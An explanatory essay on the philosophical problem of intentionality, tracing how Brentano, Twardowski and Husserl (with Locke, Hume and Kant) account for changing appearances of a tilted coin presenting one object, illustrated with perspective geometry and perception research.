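# Brentano's and Husserl's problem of intentionality: how changing appearances come to be about objects

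## One object, many appearances

Intentionality is the property of a mental state of being about something, or directed at it. A belief about Paris, a fear of spiders and the sight of a coin on a table all have it. The word comes from medieval philosophy, and Franz Brentano (1838–1917) brought it back into use in 1874. It has little to do with acting on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) explains that an intention to act is only one of many mental states that are about things, along with beliefs, hopes, loves and hatreds. Brentano's student Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it. Much of his work asks how experiences that keep changing can be about an object that does not change.

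The outline of a coin lying on a table is a circle to someone leaning over it, an ellipse from a chair, and a thin bar from table height. Its highlights move as the viewer moves, and it takes up less of the view from across the room. Yet a person who walks round the table sees one coin with one shape. In *The Puzzle of Perception*, Madary introduces the puzzle to beginners by asking how one object can look both elliptical and circular at the same time, though philosophers still dispute whether a tilted coin looks elliptical in any sense. An appearance is the way a thing looks, or otherwise shows itself, from one place at one time. A thing's perspectival shape is the shape it has from a viewpoint, such as the coin's ellipse.

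### Directedness, unity and objectivity

The coin raises three questions, and an answer to one of them need not answer the others.

The question of directedness is what makes a state about anything at all. A causal link between an object and a pattern isn't enough. A puddle can reflect a coin as a neat ellipse, but nobody thinks the puddle is aware of the coin. A state can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when a reader loves Anna Karenina, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Moran (2013), in *Intentionality*, finds the modern form of the question in a letter Immanuel Kant wrote in 1772, and cites the philosopher Robert Brandom's reading of it. On that reading, Kant wanted to know what makes ideas even seem to point beyond themselves, which must be asked before whether they amount to knowledge.

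The problem of unity is to explain what makes different appearances present the same coin. Even if every look at the coin is about something, each look could be about a different thing, a round thing now and an oval thing a moment later. The explanation also has to allow for error, because someone could swap the coin for an identical-looking one while the viewer blinks, and the viewer would still take it to be the same coin.

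We experience something as objective when it seems to exist independently of our perceiving it. The coin seems to be there whether or not anyone looks, and to have an underside at this moment. An afterimage, the coloured blotch that lingers after a bright flash, can persist as one blotch for several seconds, but it drifts wherever the eyes go and does not seem to be a thing in the room. Some theories treat seeing red as merely a way of being appeared to. Moran argues that they leave out the sense that the red thing exists apart from its appearing and has other sides.

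### What the outline leaves open

For the coin, simple geometry shows that the pattern at the eye does not determine what the object is.

When a flat circular disc is far enough away, its light reaches the eye in nearly parallel rays. If the disc starts face-on and turns by an angle t about a vertical axis, its apparent height stays the same, but its apparent width is multiplied by cos t because part of the width now runs along the line of sight. A point at (x, y) on the disc appears at (x cos t, y) in the image, so the circle becomes an ellipse whose width is cos t times its height. At 60 degrees, the ellipse is half as wide as it is high. An actual oval with that shape has the same outline when seen face-on.

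The disc and the oval are only two of the many flat shapes that can produce the same outline. If a flat ellipse has a true width-to-height ratio of r and is tilted by an angle t, its outline has a ratio of r cos t. For every r of 0.5 or more, some tilt gives an outline with a ratio of 0.5.

| True width ÷ height (r) | Tilt (t) | Outline width ÷ height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0° | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | 30° | 0.5 |
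| 0.71 | 45° | 0.5 |
| 1.00 (the coin) | 60° | 0.5 |
| 2.00 | 75.5° | 0.5 |

The outline also fails to fix which edge is nearer, or whether the disc is small and close or large and far away.

Closer up, the rays are no longer parallel and the near side of the disc appears a little larger, but this helps less than one might expect. Palmer, in *Perceptual Disambiguation of Projected Ellipses*, had people view projected ellipses from a single direction and reconstruct the slant and proportions of the ellipse behind the image. Correct perspective reduced their errors about the proportions only slightly. For slant, they did best when they used both eyes and the ellipse had a broken path. Using both eyes adds information because each gets a slightly different image. *How small changes to one eye's retinal image can transform the perceived shape of a familiar object* gives the example of a square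 slanted to face the right eye, which casts a slightly wider image in that eye than in the left.

People also rely on assumptions about what the world usually contains. A slanted rectangle and a trapezoid seen face-on can both cast a trapezoid on the retina, but people usually see a slanted rectangle. Taya and Sato (2018), in *Orientation-specific learning of the prior assumption for 3D slant perception*, attribute this to a learned expectation, or prior, that rectangles are more common than trapezoids. To test this, they showed people many trapezoidal images inside a surrounding surface that made them look like flat trapezoids. Afterwards the participants relied less on shape when they judged slant, so the expectation had shifted with experience. The shift was largely specific to the axis of slant they had trained on, which suggests that the expectation is narrower than a general belief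 about rectangles.

There may be a competing assumption that surfaces face the viewer. *The venetian-blind effect* points out that a small surface takes up an area of the retinal image proportional to the cosine of its slant, so surfaces that face the viewer fill more of the image than steeply slanted ones. A bias towards seeing surfaces face-on would therefore have some basis in image statistics. For a tilted coin, the assumption that shapes are regular favours a regular shape at a slant, while the assumption that surfaces face the viewer favours an oval seen face-on.

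Displays in which cues from one eye conflict strongly with cues from both eyes give the most direct evidence that the pattern does not determine which object a viewer sees. *The cost of aiming for the best answers* reports that viewers of such displays can switch at will between seeing a slanted rectangle and seeing a trapezoid, even when the display does not change.

A second look at the coin can narrow the family of possible shapes. Suppose the outline's ratio of width to height is 0.5, and then about 0.87 after the disc has turned 30 degrees with the same face in view. Among flat ellipses turning about a vertical axis, only a circle fits both numbers. The calculation is sound, but only someone who already takes the two outlines to come from one rigid thing can use it, so it presupposes an answer to the question of unity.

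### Perceptual constancy

Perceptual constancy means perceiving a property, such as shape or size, as the same while the sensory pattern it causes changes. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* gives everyday examples. Two telephone poles look the same size at 1 metre and at 100 metres. A speaker's voice sounds equally loud from a metre away and from across the room. An unpainted cup looks like a single colour even though half of it is in shadow.

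Textbooks define constancy as stability of response under changing conditions. Cohen objects that nothing strictly meets this definition, because anyone can tell the near pole from the far one and the lit side of the cup from the shaded side. He cites a 1986 experiment by Arend and Reeves in which people adjusted a coloured patch under one light to match another patch under a different light. People made large adjustments when asked to match hue and saturation, but very small ones when asked to make the patches look as if they were cut from the same piece of paper. Both the stable aspect and the changing aspect were therefore available to them, and which one they used depended on the instructions. Cohen concludes that nobody yet has a general account of which similarities a case of constancy requires. This is a reason for caution about using constancy as an explanation, since saying that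 the coin looks round from everywhere "because of shape constancy" mostly just names what needs explaining.

Two kinds of description help separate what changes from what stays the same. A viewer-centred description uses coordinates fixed to the observer: the coin is half a metre ahead, its face turned 60 degrees to the left and its right edge nearer than its left. An object-centred description uses coordinates fixed to the object: the coin is a flat disc, with every point of the rim equally far from the centre and a head stamped on one face. When the observer walks round the table, the viewer-centred description changes at every step, while the object-centred one stays the same.

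A viewer-centred description of a coin describes the coin itself, not the pattern of light it causes on the retina. The description includes the coin's tilt, which the outline alone does not determine. Green and Schellenberg (2017), in *Spatial perception*, distinguish a thing's intrinsic properties, such as the rectangular top of a box, from its perspectival properties, which it has in relation to a location. Any perceiver in the same position would meet the same perspectival properties, so "viewer-centred" does not mean private. These properties depend on the box and the location, and the box would have them even if nobody were there to look.

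Much of the computational work that Cohen surveys treats perception as an inverse problem. The signal at the senses depends on both the object and the viewing conditions, and the task is to separate the two. For colour, that means estimating the illumination and removing its effect. For the coin, the same strategy would mean estimating the tilt and dividing the outline's ratio by cos t, which recovers r and gives an object-centred shape.

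A less familiar family of models skips that step and checks whether a change in conditions could account for the difference between two signals. Researchers developed these models for colour, but Cohen thinks the lesson may carry over to other kinds of constancy. In the coin example, a model would check whether turning the coin could change its outline from 0.5 to 0.87. If so, the two appearances can count as appearances of one thing before anyone has worked out its shape. Cohen thinks this undercuts the common claim that tracking and re-identifying objects depends on representing properties that stay the same under all conditions. If he is right, unity does not obviously require an object-centred description, and a theory of how people recover true shape may not explain how they see one thing.

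### Locke, Hume and Kant

At the end of the seventeenth century, Locke held in *An essay concerning human understanding* that a globe of one colour imprints on the mind only the idea of "a flat circle, variously shadowed". Judgment, trained by habit, then changes the appearance into its cause, so fast that people take the result for what they sensed, much as a reader notices the ideas and hardly sees the letters. Locke agreed with his friend William Molyneux that a man born blind, who knew cubes and spheres by touch, could not tell them apart by sight when he first saw them. On this view, people learn to see solid objects through experience. Cohen reviews evidence that newborn infants and goldfish show some size constancy, which counts against Locke's view, at least as a full explanation. Locke also assumes that appearances have outer causes, which is part of what an account of objectivity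 was supposed to explain.

David Hume would not grant that assumption. In his example from *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it while the real table stays the same, and he infers that only an image was ever present to the mind. The inference is doubtful, because if apparent size is a relation between the table and a place, as with Green and Schellenberg's perspectival properties, then one unchanging table can have a different apparent size from each place, and no second, shrinking item has to exist. But this objection doesn't answer Hume's question about why people believe in lasting objects. In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, he observes that when he shuts his eyes and opens them again, his furniture looks just as it did. The two perceptions are so alike that the mind takes them for one, and it then covers the interruption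 with the "fiction of a continu'd existence". Resemblance doesn't explain the coin well, however, because a coin tilted at 60 degrees has an outline more like that of a narrow oval seen face-on than like its own outline from above. Hume also appealed to what he called coherence. When he comes back after an hour, his fire has burned low, but it has changed in the way that fires regularly do. Coherence explains the coin much better, though Hume thought it too weak to support the whole belief by itself.

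Kant built his account on that sort of regularity. According to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), we can't step outside our representations to compare them with the object, which we can think of only as "something in general = x". The object still constrains our representations, because those that relate to one object must agree with one another and can't be haphazard. To think of a triangle as an object is to be conscious of combining three straight lines according to a rule by which such a figure can always be produced. For a coin, the cosine relation between tilt and outline would be part of such a rule, though the example isn't Kant's. His proposal ties directedness and objectivity closely to unity, since appearances relate to an object by being connected under rules in a single consciousness. But he was looking for the conditions that any object must meet, and in these passages he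 says little about how the appearances of one particular coin belong together as it turns. Brentano started instead with the single mental act and its object.

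## Brentano and Twardowski on the object of a mental act

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano wanted to set psychology apart from physics and physiology, so he looked for a mark that every mental phenomenon has and no physical phenomenon has. A phenomenon, for him, is something that appears to consciousness. Mental phenomena are acts such as hearing a sound, doubting and hoping. His examples of physical phenomena are a colour, a figure, a chord, warmth and a smell, so the term does not cover atoms or lumps of metal. By "presentation" he means the act of presenting, not what the act presents, and to be presented is simply to appear.

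Brentano's mark of the mental is that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". He called this "intentional inexistence", a term from medieval philosophy that has misled readers into taking the prefix to mean "non" rather than "in". Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, explains that an object inexists in an act by existing in it. Brentano had in mind Aristotle's account of perception, on which an eye that sees something blue takes on the form of blueness without its matter. Crane adds that Brentano did not introduce the idea to deal with nonexistent things such as unicorns. Brentano also used the phrases "reference to a content" and "direction toward an object", which Crane thinks express the same idea. So for Brentano in 1874, the content of an act and its object are the same.

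Brentano sorted mental acts into three classes by how they relate to their objects. Presentation is the basic one, and the other two build on it. A judgement accepts or rejects the existence of the presented object, so judging that it is raining means acknowledging the existence of rain. Brentano's theory has no propositions, whereas many later philosophers treat judgement as a relation to a proposition, something that a whole sentence expresses. The third class, love and hate, includes emotions, desires and acts of will, all of which are for or against their objects.

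Brentano insisted that even pain rests on a presentation. Someone with a cut foot has a presentation of a quality in the foot, and the feeling of pain accompanies that presentation. Every mental act also has itself as a secondary object, because a person who hears a sound is aware of hearing it. Brentano treated this awareness as part of the hearing itself, since a separate act of awareness would need a further act to make it conscious, and so on without end.

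### Only phenomena

The objects of these acts are not the ordinary things most people think they see. Brentano cited an experiment in which Locke warmed one hand, cooled the other and put both in the same basin of water. The water felt cold to one hand and warm to the other, so neither warmth nor cold could really be in it. Pressure on the eye can also produce colours with no coloured thing in view, and things in different places can appear to be in the same place. Brentano concluded that what we perceive outwardly does not exist outside us as it appears. The basin experiment alone does not establish this, since it concerns felt temperature and not shape. But Brentano also argued that a world that causes our sensations and resembles them only in certain respects would explain them equally well.

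Physical phenomena are therefore "signs of something real", which causes our presentations of them. Brentano thought we could probably prove only that relations among these causes resemble the relations of shape and size that we perceive. In inner perception, by contrast, a mental act exists just as it appears to the person who has it. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, adopts the name "methodological phenomenalism" for this position. Unlike a phenomenalist proper, who holds that the world consists of appearances, Brentano believed in a reality behind them but thought that no science could study it. Seron (2018), in *Intentionality and Epistemological Relativity*, infers from this that perceiving a body's effects is not perceiving the body, even indirectly.

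On this account, someone who looks at a tilted coin performs a mental act whose object is a coloured figure. A second look is a second act, which contains another figure. This explains how each act is directed at something, because each contains something that appears. But neither this account nor Brentano's other doctrines explain how both acts can be about the same coin.

Both figures could be signs of one real thing, but a shared cause does not single out the coin, because the lamp and the viewer's eyes also help to cause both figures. A shared cause also would not explain why the viewer sees one coin, since on Brentano's view the viewer does not experience the cause.

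Brentano also taught that all the acts a person performs at one moment form a single consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* gives the example of someone hearing a melody while tasting wine and enjoying a view. This unity joins the acts, but the melody and the wine remain two things. For objects that take time, he proposed that a tone stays in consciousness for a while, altered from present to past, as the next one sounds. A viewer might likewise retain the ellipse while the circle comes into view, and so be able to compare them, but people retain successive tones in the same way without taking them for one tone. Judgement can't supply the missing identity either, because it only accepts or rejects what a presentation has already provided. Brentano, however, was drawing a line between two sciences and had not set out to explain how people perceive lasting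 things.

### Whether sensation has a direction

Even the answer about directedness is open to dispute. Tănăsescu (2017), in *The Intentionality of Sensation and the Problem of Classification of Philosophical Sciences*, argues that sensation, as Brentano describes it, contains a content but is not directed at it. If direction is more than containment, it should consist in some feature of the act. Judgements have such a feature, because they accept or reject, and so do love and hate. A presentation is neither for nor against anything. One can present white or black, but not present white positively or negatively, and when one sees red, red simply appears.

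Tănăsescu considers two features that might fill the gap and rejects both. The pleasure or displeasure that comes with a sensation belongs to the act's awareness of itself, and the belief that the red thing is really there is a judgement that rests on the sensation. A critic might answer that a sensation is directed at this red because it is a sensation of this red and not that green. Tănăsescu replies that being *of* a content is different from being *about* it, and that if "direction" means only containment, Brentano has used two terms for one feature.

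The textual evidence favours the critic. Tănăsescu himself cites a passage where Brentano says that the act of sensation is directed at the physical phenomenon as its primary object. Fisette, in *Brentano on Presenting Something as an Intentional Object*, quotes another where Brentano says that hearing is properly directed at the sound and only incidentally at itself. We would also expect redundant wording if, as Crane holds, Brentano was giving several names to one feature. Still, Tănăsescu has found a real weakness. If directedness in sensation is only the presence of a colour, then nothing in the sensation refers beyond the colour to a coin. Husserl accepted that consequence and denied that sensations are acts, treating them as material that an act interprets.

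### Twardowski's three arguments

Kazimierz Twardowski (1866–1938), one of Brentano's students, separated content from object in his 1894 thesis, published in English as *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1977). He took the distinction from an 1890 text by Alois Höfler and Alexius Meinong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but his treatment of thoughts whose objects don't exist was original. Michon, in *Twardowski on Content and Meaning*, points out that Twardowski also made content the carrier of a word's meaning.

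Twardowski explained the distinction by comparing presenting with painting. The words "a painted landscape" can refer to a picture, which is not a landscape, or to a stretch of countryside that somebody has painted, which is still a landscape. Similarly, "what is presented" can mean the content, which is in the mind as the picture is on the canvas, or the object that the content presents.

Twardowski's first argument for distinguishing a presentation's content from its object starts from true denials. Someone who correctly denies that a golden mountain exists must have a presentation of one, so the presentation and its content exist. The object, the golden mountain, does not exist, so it cannot be the content.

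Brentano held that a judgement rejects the very thing that the presentation presents. On his 1874 view, that thing exists in the mind whenever anyone thinks of it, so someone who denies that the golden mountain exists is rejecting something that exists. A defender could say that the denial concerns only the world outside the mind, but then the thing rejected is not the content. So the argument succeeds against Brentano, but it does not establish Twardowski's further claim that every presentation has an object, existing or not, because one could equally conclude that the thought of a golden mountain has a content and no object.

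The second argument is that the content and the object of a thought have different properties. A golden mountain would be made of gold and bigger than some other mountains, whereas the content of the thought has no size and contains no metal. The argument works well for mountains and coins, but for simple sensations it assumes a difference that Brentano denied. On his view, the red that appears is both the content and the object, and it is red.

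The third argument uses two descriptions of one place. "The city on the site of the Roman Juvavum" and "the birthplace of Mozart" both name Salzburg, but they call up different contents, and a person can understand both without realising that they name the same city. Since the one object has two contents, it can't be identical with either. A defender of containment could reply that there are two objects in two acts, with some connection between them outside the mind. But someone who learns that Mozart was born on the site of Juvavum seems to learn that two things they had thought of are the same, whereas the reply implies that they are still distinct.

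Twardowski's argument could also apply to the coin. The elliptical look and the round look could be two contents that present one object, and a person could then be seeing the same lasting thing throughout. But Twardowski starts with a single city, whose identity is a historical fact, and infers that the contents differ from it. To explain how people perceive a coin, we have to start with the different contents and show how they present a single object.

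Twardowski offers little to explain why these two contents share an object. Tienson (2013), in *Kasimir Twardowski on the content of presentations*, describes the relation between a content and its object as sui generis, meaning that it does not reduce to any other relation. Tienson adds that the content is never itself directly presented, which at least means that the viewer is not looking at an inner picture. But calling the relation sui generis does not explain why the two contents share an object, and resemblance explains it no better than it did for Hume.

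### Husserl on Jupiter

In the *Logical Investigations* (1901), Husserl attacked the idea that a mental act contains its object. His example was a thought of the god Jupiter. If the object existed in the act, Jupiter would be among the act's parts, but however we take the act apart, we don't find a god in it. Jupiter isn't outside the mind either. In the words Crane quotes, the object "does not exist at all". Yet the thought still occurs and is still of Jupiter, so a thought can be about something without containing it or standing in a relation to anything that exists. Husserl added that nothing in the experience changes if the object is real, so the same must hold for thoughts about an actual statesman or cathedral.

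Brentano could reply that, on his view, an act contains its object only in a special sense. Fisette reports that in Brentano's later lectures, the heard sound contains the sound in a "modified" way. But a Jupiter in a modified sense is not a god, just as a landscape in the sense of a picture is not countryside. So it is not what someone thinking of Jupiter is thinking of. This defence leads to Twardowski's distinction between an act's content and its object.

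The view that a mental act contains its object also raises a problem when the thing thought of exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brentano's students complained that it duplicates the world, since someone who thinks of Paris would be thinking of a mental item as well as, or instead of, the city. Two people could then never think of the same thing. If they looked at a coin on a table, each would see a private figure, and neither would see the coin they could both pick up.

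Husserl and Twardowski agreed that the object is not in the act, but they disagreed about thoughts of things that don't exist, such as the god Jupiter. Twardowski held that such a thought has an object that doesn't exist, while Husserl held that there is only the act, with its particular content. Husserl's view avoids positing non-existent things, but it means that the content alone must make the thought one of Jupiter and not of Mars. His account of how content does this is part of his work on perception.

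### The revision of 1911

Brentano himself gave up the view that a mental act contains its object. Taieb (2017), in *Intentionality and Reference*, dates Brentano's dissatisfaction with it to about 1904 and quotes his remark that it would be highly paradoxical for a man to promise to marry a being of reason and keep his word by marrying a real person. A being of reason here is something that exists but can neither act on anything nor be acted on.

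When Brentano reissued part of the *Psychology* in 1911, he added an appendix with a new account of how thinking relates to its object. He argued that one house can be larger than another only if both exist, whereas thinking of something requires only that the thinker exist. Thinking is therefore not strictly a relation, and he called it "quasi-relational". He also now held that only things, meaning concrete particulars, can be objects of thought. We may say that a centaur "has being as an object", but this means only that somebody is thinking of a centaur, and he compared it to saying that the sun rises.

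Critics doubt that the new word explains much. Crane says it does little more than draw attention to the phenomenon that needs explaining. Brentano compared describing a thinker to thinking of someone who loves flowers. We think of the person directly and of the flowers obliquely, and in the same way we can't describe a thinker without bringing in an object. This explains why talk of thinking looks relational, but not what makes a thought about centaurs differ from one about flowers. Many interpreters fill the gap with an adverb. On their reading, to think of a centaur is to think "centaur-ly", which is a way of thinking just as running fast is a way of running. Taieb finds no explicit statement of this view in Brentano. In his last years, Brentano changed his mind again and allowed relations in which only one side exists.

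The revision improved Brentano's account of the coin, because a single coin could now be the object of many acts, as it could not be in 1874. In a 1908 manuscript that Fisette quotes, Brentano allows several acts of thinking to have the same object. One person can think of a particular red point by its colour and exact place, and also less definitely, as something red or as something here. But the thought of something red also fits countless other things, and Brentano does not say what makes it a thought about this point. He also held that when the object exists, the thinker stands in a further relation to it, a "peculiar" kind of similarity. Similarity cannot explain this either, since a thought that is similar to one coin is just as similar to its exact duplicate.

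### Whether Brentano ever put the object in the mind

Some scholars think Brentano never held that the object of a thought is contained in the mind, so he had no such view to give up. On what they call the orthodox reading, Brentano held in 1874 that the object exists in the mind and depends on it. This reading goes back to his pupil Anton Marty, and Roderick Chisholm revived it in the twentieth century. Kent, Sauer and Antonelli hold instead that "intentional inexistence" was a neutral way of saying that an act has an object, without claiming anything about where the object is or how it exists.

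The texts strongly support the orthodox reading. Brentano wrote that the object is within the act, and he described this as "mental inhabitation". In his earlier book on Aristotle he had said that coldness is present as a physical quality in the cold thing and as an object in the person who feels it. In the *Psychology* he held that physical phenomena have only intentional existence. According to Taieb, Brentano called immanent objects "unreal" in lectures of the 1880s, meaning that they exist but have no causal power. The orthodox reading also explains why he announced in 1911, as an important innovation, that only things can be objects of thought. He would hardly have needed to announce this if he had always taken ordinary things to be the objects.

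Opponents rely above all on a letter of March 1905, in which Brentano told Marty that he had never identified the immanent object with the object as presented. The letter is weak evidence of what he thought in 1874, because he wrote it three decades later, after he had turned against immanent objects. Opponents also cite his 1874 remark that the concept of sound is not a relative concept, so that to think of a sound is not to think of something heard. This is better evidence, but it is about what the concept includes. The concept of an afterimage's colour needn't include being seen either, yet the coloured patch exists only while someone sees it.

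The literal reading of the 1874 text therefore seems more likely. Chisholm added that Brentano posited mental objects so that a thought about a unicorn would have something to be about, but this motive is much less secure. Crane, who also takes the containment literally, points out that in 1874 Brentano gave horses the same status as unicorns, since all objects of thought were phenomena. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a middle phase in which Brentano already allowed objects outside consciousness, the view that most influenced his students.

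### Chisholm's test on sentences

In his mid-1950s paper "Sentences about Believing", Chisholm turned Brentano's thesis into a linguistic test. He hoped to show that purely physical terms can't describe the mind, and he looked for logical peculiarities in the sentences we use about it, of which Crane lists three.

One is that a sentence can be true even if the object it mentions does not exist. "Ann is looking for a two-headed coin" can be true although there is no such coin, while "Ann is sitting on a two-headed coin" can't. Another is that replacing one name with another for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. Ben may believe that Mozart's birthplace is in Germany without believing that Salzburg is, even though Mozart's birthplace is Salzburg. The last is that the truth of a whole sentence may not depend on the truth of the sentence inside it. Whether the coin is silver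 does not settle whether Ann believes that it is.

Crane objects that Chisholm's version is not Brentano's thesis. Brentano was classifying phenomena rather than sentences. He did not treat judgements as attitudes to propositions, a notion that Bertrand Russell introduced thirty years later, and he did not use intentionality to refute physicalism. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson nevertheless presented Chisholm's version as Brentano's. The mistake is understandable because the standard English edition prints the 1874 text together with the 1911 appendix, where Brentano does say that the object of a thought need not exist. Chisholm's point about existence matches that later doctrine fairly well.

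Apart from misreading Brentano, the test has trouble as a mark of the mental, because it lets in sentences that describe nobody's mind and leaves out some that do. "It is possible that the coin is a fake" passes the third part, since its truth does not depend on whether the coin is a fake, but it describes nobody's mind. "Ann sees the coin", in its ordinary use, passes no part of the test, although seeing was among Brentano's first examples of a mental act. The sentence implies that there is a coin, stays true if we call the coin by another name, and has no other sentence inside it.

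## Husserl on how a series of appearances presents one thing

Husserl held that the object is not part of the mental act, so only the act's content could explain what the act is about and how different appearances can present the same coin. He gave a first account in the *Logical Investigations* (1900–01) and a fuller one in 1913.

### Sensations that nobody sees

Suppose someone looks at a coin tilted at 60 degrees. According to *Theory of Intentionality* (McIntyre and Smith, 1989), the sense-datum theories of Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore divide seeing a thing into two acts. The viewer would first sense a coloured patch, here an ellipse, and then infer that a coin is causing it.

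Husserl thought that seeing the coin is a single act. The act contains sensations and "apprehends" them, which means that it takes them as showing something. The viewer sees the coin, not the sensations. The sensations are not silver or elliptical, because colours and shapes belong to things, while sensations belong to experiences. Locke thought the viewer starts with the idea of a flat figure and quickly overlooks it, but Husserl's account includes no such figure.

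The same sensations can allow different apprehensions, so a viewer could take what she sees to be the tilted coin or a narrow oval seen face-on. But she could not take it to be just anything, because the apprehension has to be compatible with the sensations.

### Matter, quality and fulfilment

Husserl held that every act has a quality and a matter. Its quality is the kind of act, such as perceiving, wishing or judging. Its matter makes it about a particular object, presented in a particular way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* quotes his examples, the assertions that 2 × 2 = 4 and that Ibsen is the principal founder of modern dramatic realism. Both have the quality of judgement but differ in matter. Twardowski's two thoughts of Salzburg would also differ in matter, although they have the same object.

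For Husserl, matter is a type that many acts can share, just as many things can share a shape. Two people who look at a coin on a table from the same chair, one after the other, have separate experiences of the coin with the same matter. So far this adds little to Twardowski's distinction between content and object. McIntyre and Smith admit that saying an act has a matter only labels whatever gives the act its direction.

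For Husserl, an intention is an act's directedness at something. It is empty when a person thinks of a thing without having it in view, and later experience fulfils it by showing the thing to be as the person meant it. Kidd (2017), in *Re-examining Husserl's Non-Conceptualism in the Logical Investigations*, gives the example of someone who reads that the cherry trees in Central Park are in bloom and then goes to see them. The fulfilment combines the belief, the sight of the trees, and a recognition that these are the trees the belief was about. Husserl called the relation between the two acts, believing and seeing, *Deckung*, or coincidence. Kidd argues that the acts coincide because they have the same type of matter, and that they differ in how fully the trees themselves are present. He concedes that Husserl begins with a weaker use of *Deckung*, which leaves open how two acts come to refer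 to the same object.

Someone who sees the tail of a coin and expects a head on the back has an empty intention towards the hidden side. If she turns the coin over and finds a head, the sight fulfils the intention. If she finds a second tail, it disappoints her. In both cases she takes what she now sees to be the back of the coin she was looking at. A blank disc on the next table would not disappoint her, because she expected nothing of it. So disappointment, as much as fulfilment, connects two appearances to one thing. Brentano's theory of 1874 contained nothing that could make this connection.

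### One side at a time

Husserl (1913), in *Ideen zu einer reinen Phänomenologie und phänomenologischen Philosophie* (*Ideas I*), distinguished the way things appear from the way experiences do. A thing appears only through adumbrations, which are partial appearances of it from one place at one time. Smith (2023), in *Constitution Through Noema and Horizon*, notes that the German word, *Abschattung*, literally means a shading. The coin's elliptical look is an adumbration of its roundness, and a bright patch near the rim may be an adumbration of a uniform silver. A viewer can also attend to her own experience of seeing the coin, but that experience doesn't appear to her from an angle and has no far side.

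Better eyes would not remove this one-sidedness. *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature* (2026) uses the example of a cup to argue that a perceived object always and necessarily has more parts, functions and properties than a single act can take in. Longer inspection would not exhaust the object either. Husserl wrote, in a passage quoted in *Quantum Reconstructions as Stepping Stones toward Psi-Doxastic Interpretations?* (2024), that however far experience goes, there remains "a horizon of determinable indeterminateness". He later told students that outer perception constantly claims to do something that by its own nature it cannot do.

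Husserl explains objectivity largely through this contrast between the coin and an afterimage. The coin seems independent of the viewer because every appearance presents it as having more to it than that appearance shows. An afterimage has no hidden side, so it does not seem to be a thing in the room. Nobody can completely confirm that a physical thing exists, because there is always more to check. McIntyre and Smith do not think this justifies scepticism. They ask what better proof there could be that we are right to take the world as independent of us than that we can never experience it completely. This is a weak proof, because a sufficiently orderly hallucination would never run out of further views either. It is much better as a description of what it means for something to seem independent of us.

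### The same X under changing properties

Husserl set aside the question of whether things exist in order to describe how they appear. He called this step the epoché. Someone looking at a coin still believes it exists, but the description doesn't rely on that belief. It describes what Husserl called the noema, the coin as she means it, with whatever sides and properties she takes it to have. The noesis is the part of her act of seeing that gives the act its noema.

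McIntyre and Smith write the structure of a noema in a form close to logic. For the coin, it would be "this object x, such that x is round and x is silver and so forth". Husserl calls the x the determinable X. It stands for the object considered apart from its properties, and the rest of the noema ascribes properties to it. As the viewer walks round the table, the properties she sees change from dull and turned away to bright and facing her, while the X stays the same.

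Someone can take a thing to be the same even when the properties she sees in it change a great deal. McIntyre and Smith imagine someone who walks round what looks like a tree and discovers that it is a stage prop. Husserl says that such a perception "explodes", but the walker still takes the prop to be the very thing she had seen as a tree. In the same way, someone can find that a coin is really chocolate in silver foil. Hume's appeal to resemblance could not explain how people take something to be the same thing through such a change.

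McIntyre and Smith say that Husserl does not explain how the X picks out a particular thing. They suggest that it works like the word "this", which points to what is in front of the perceiver without describing it, whereas a description such as "the author of *Waverley*" applies to whoever wrote the novels. Brentano's later account allowed a thought of "something red", which fits countless things. A "this" avoids that weakness, but it picks out a thing only if one is there to point to, so part of what makes the perception about this coin seems to lie outside the viewer's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* interprets Husserl as accepting something like this, because it reads him as holding that the context of an experience helps to determine its sense. It is harder to say whether pointing is enough to single out one of two identical coins.

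### The disc and the oval after a short walk

Husserl used the idea of a horizon, the further appearances that a present perception anticipates, to explain how the appearances of one thing are connected. A disc tilted at 60 degrees has the same outline as a face-on oval half as wide as it is high. Someone who takes the thing to be the disc anticipates that it will look rounder if she walks towards the side it faces, while someone who takes it to be the oval anticipates that it will look narrower if she walks to either side.

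If the viewer walks around by an angle w towards the side the disc faces, the disc's tilt becomes 60° − w and the oval's tilt becomes w. The outline's width-to-height ratio is |cos(60° − w)| for the disc and 0.5 × |cos w| for the oval. Negative angles in the table mean she walks the other way.

| Walk (w) | Disc | Oval |
|---|---|---|
| −49° | 0.33 (other face) | 0.33 |
| −30° | 0 (edge-on) | 0.43 |
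| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Walking 30 degrees towards the facing side is enough to tell the two apart. We would expect a different view from each of the other flat ellipses that share the original outline. If an ellipse has a true width-to-height ratio of r and a tilt of t, its outline after the same walk has a ratio of r cos(t − 30°). For example, an ellipse twice as wide as it is high, tilted at 75.5 degrees, would then look 1.4 times as wide as it is high.

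When the viewer has moved about 49 degrees the other way, the outlines of the disc and the oval match again. On the way, the disc shrinks to a line and then widens to show its other face, while the oval narrows steadily. A list of possible views would leave out this difference. *The Limit and Its Ground* (2026) argues more generally that the anticipations in a horizon have a definite order and correspond to courses the perceiver might take. Husserl tied that order to kinaesthesis, the felt course of one's own movement.

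Husserl did not give this arithmetic himself, and nobody needs it to see a coin. Most people would anticipate only that the coin will look rounder, and the words "and so forth" in the noema leave room for that vagueness. But Husserl held that the horizon of a physical thing must follow certain rules. The thing must last continuously through time, changes in its shape must obey the laws of geometry, and it must be able to interact causally with other things. The cosine relation follows from the geometrical rule. Husserl thus describes how such a rule appears to someone looking at a particular coin, which Kant hardly discussed.

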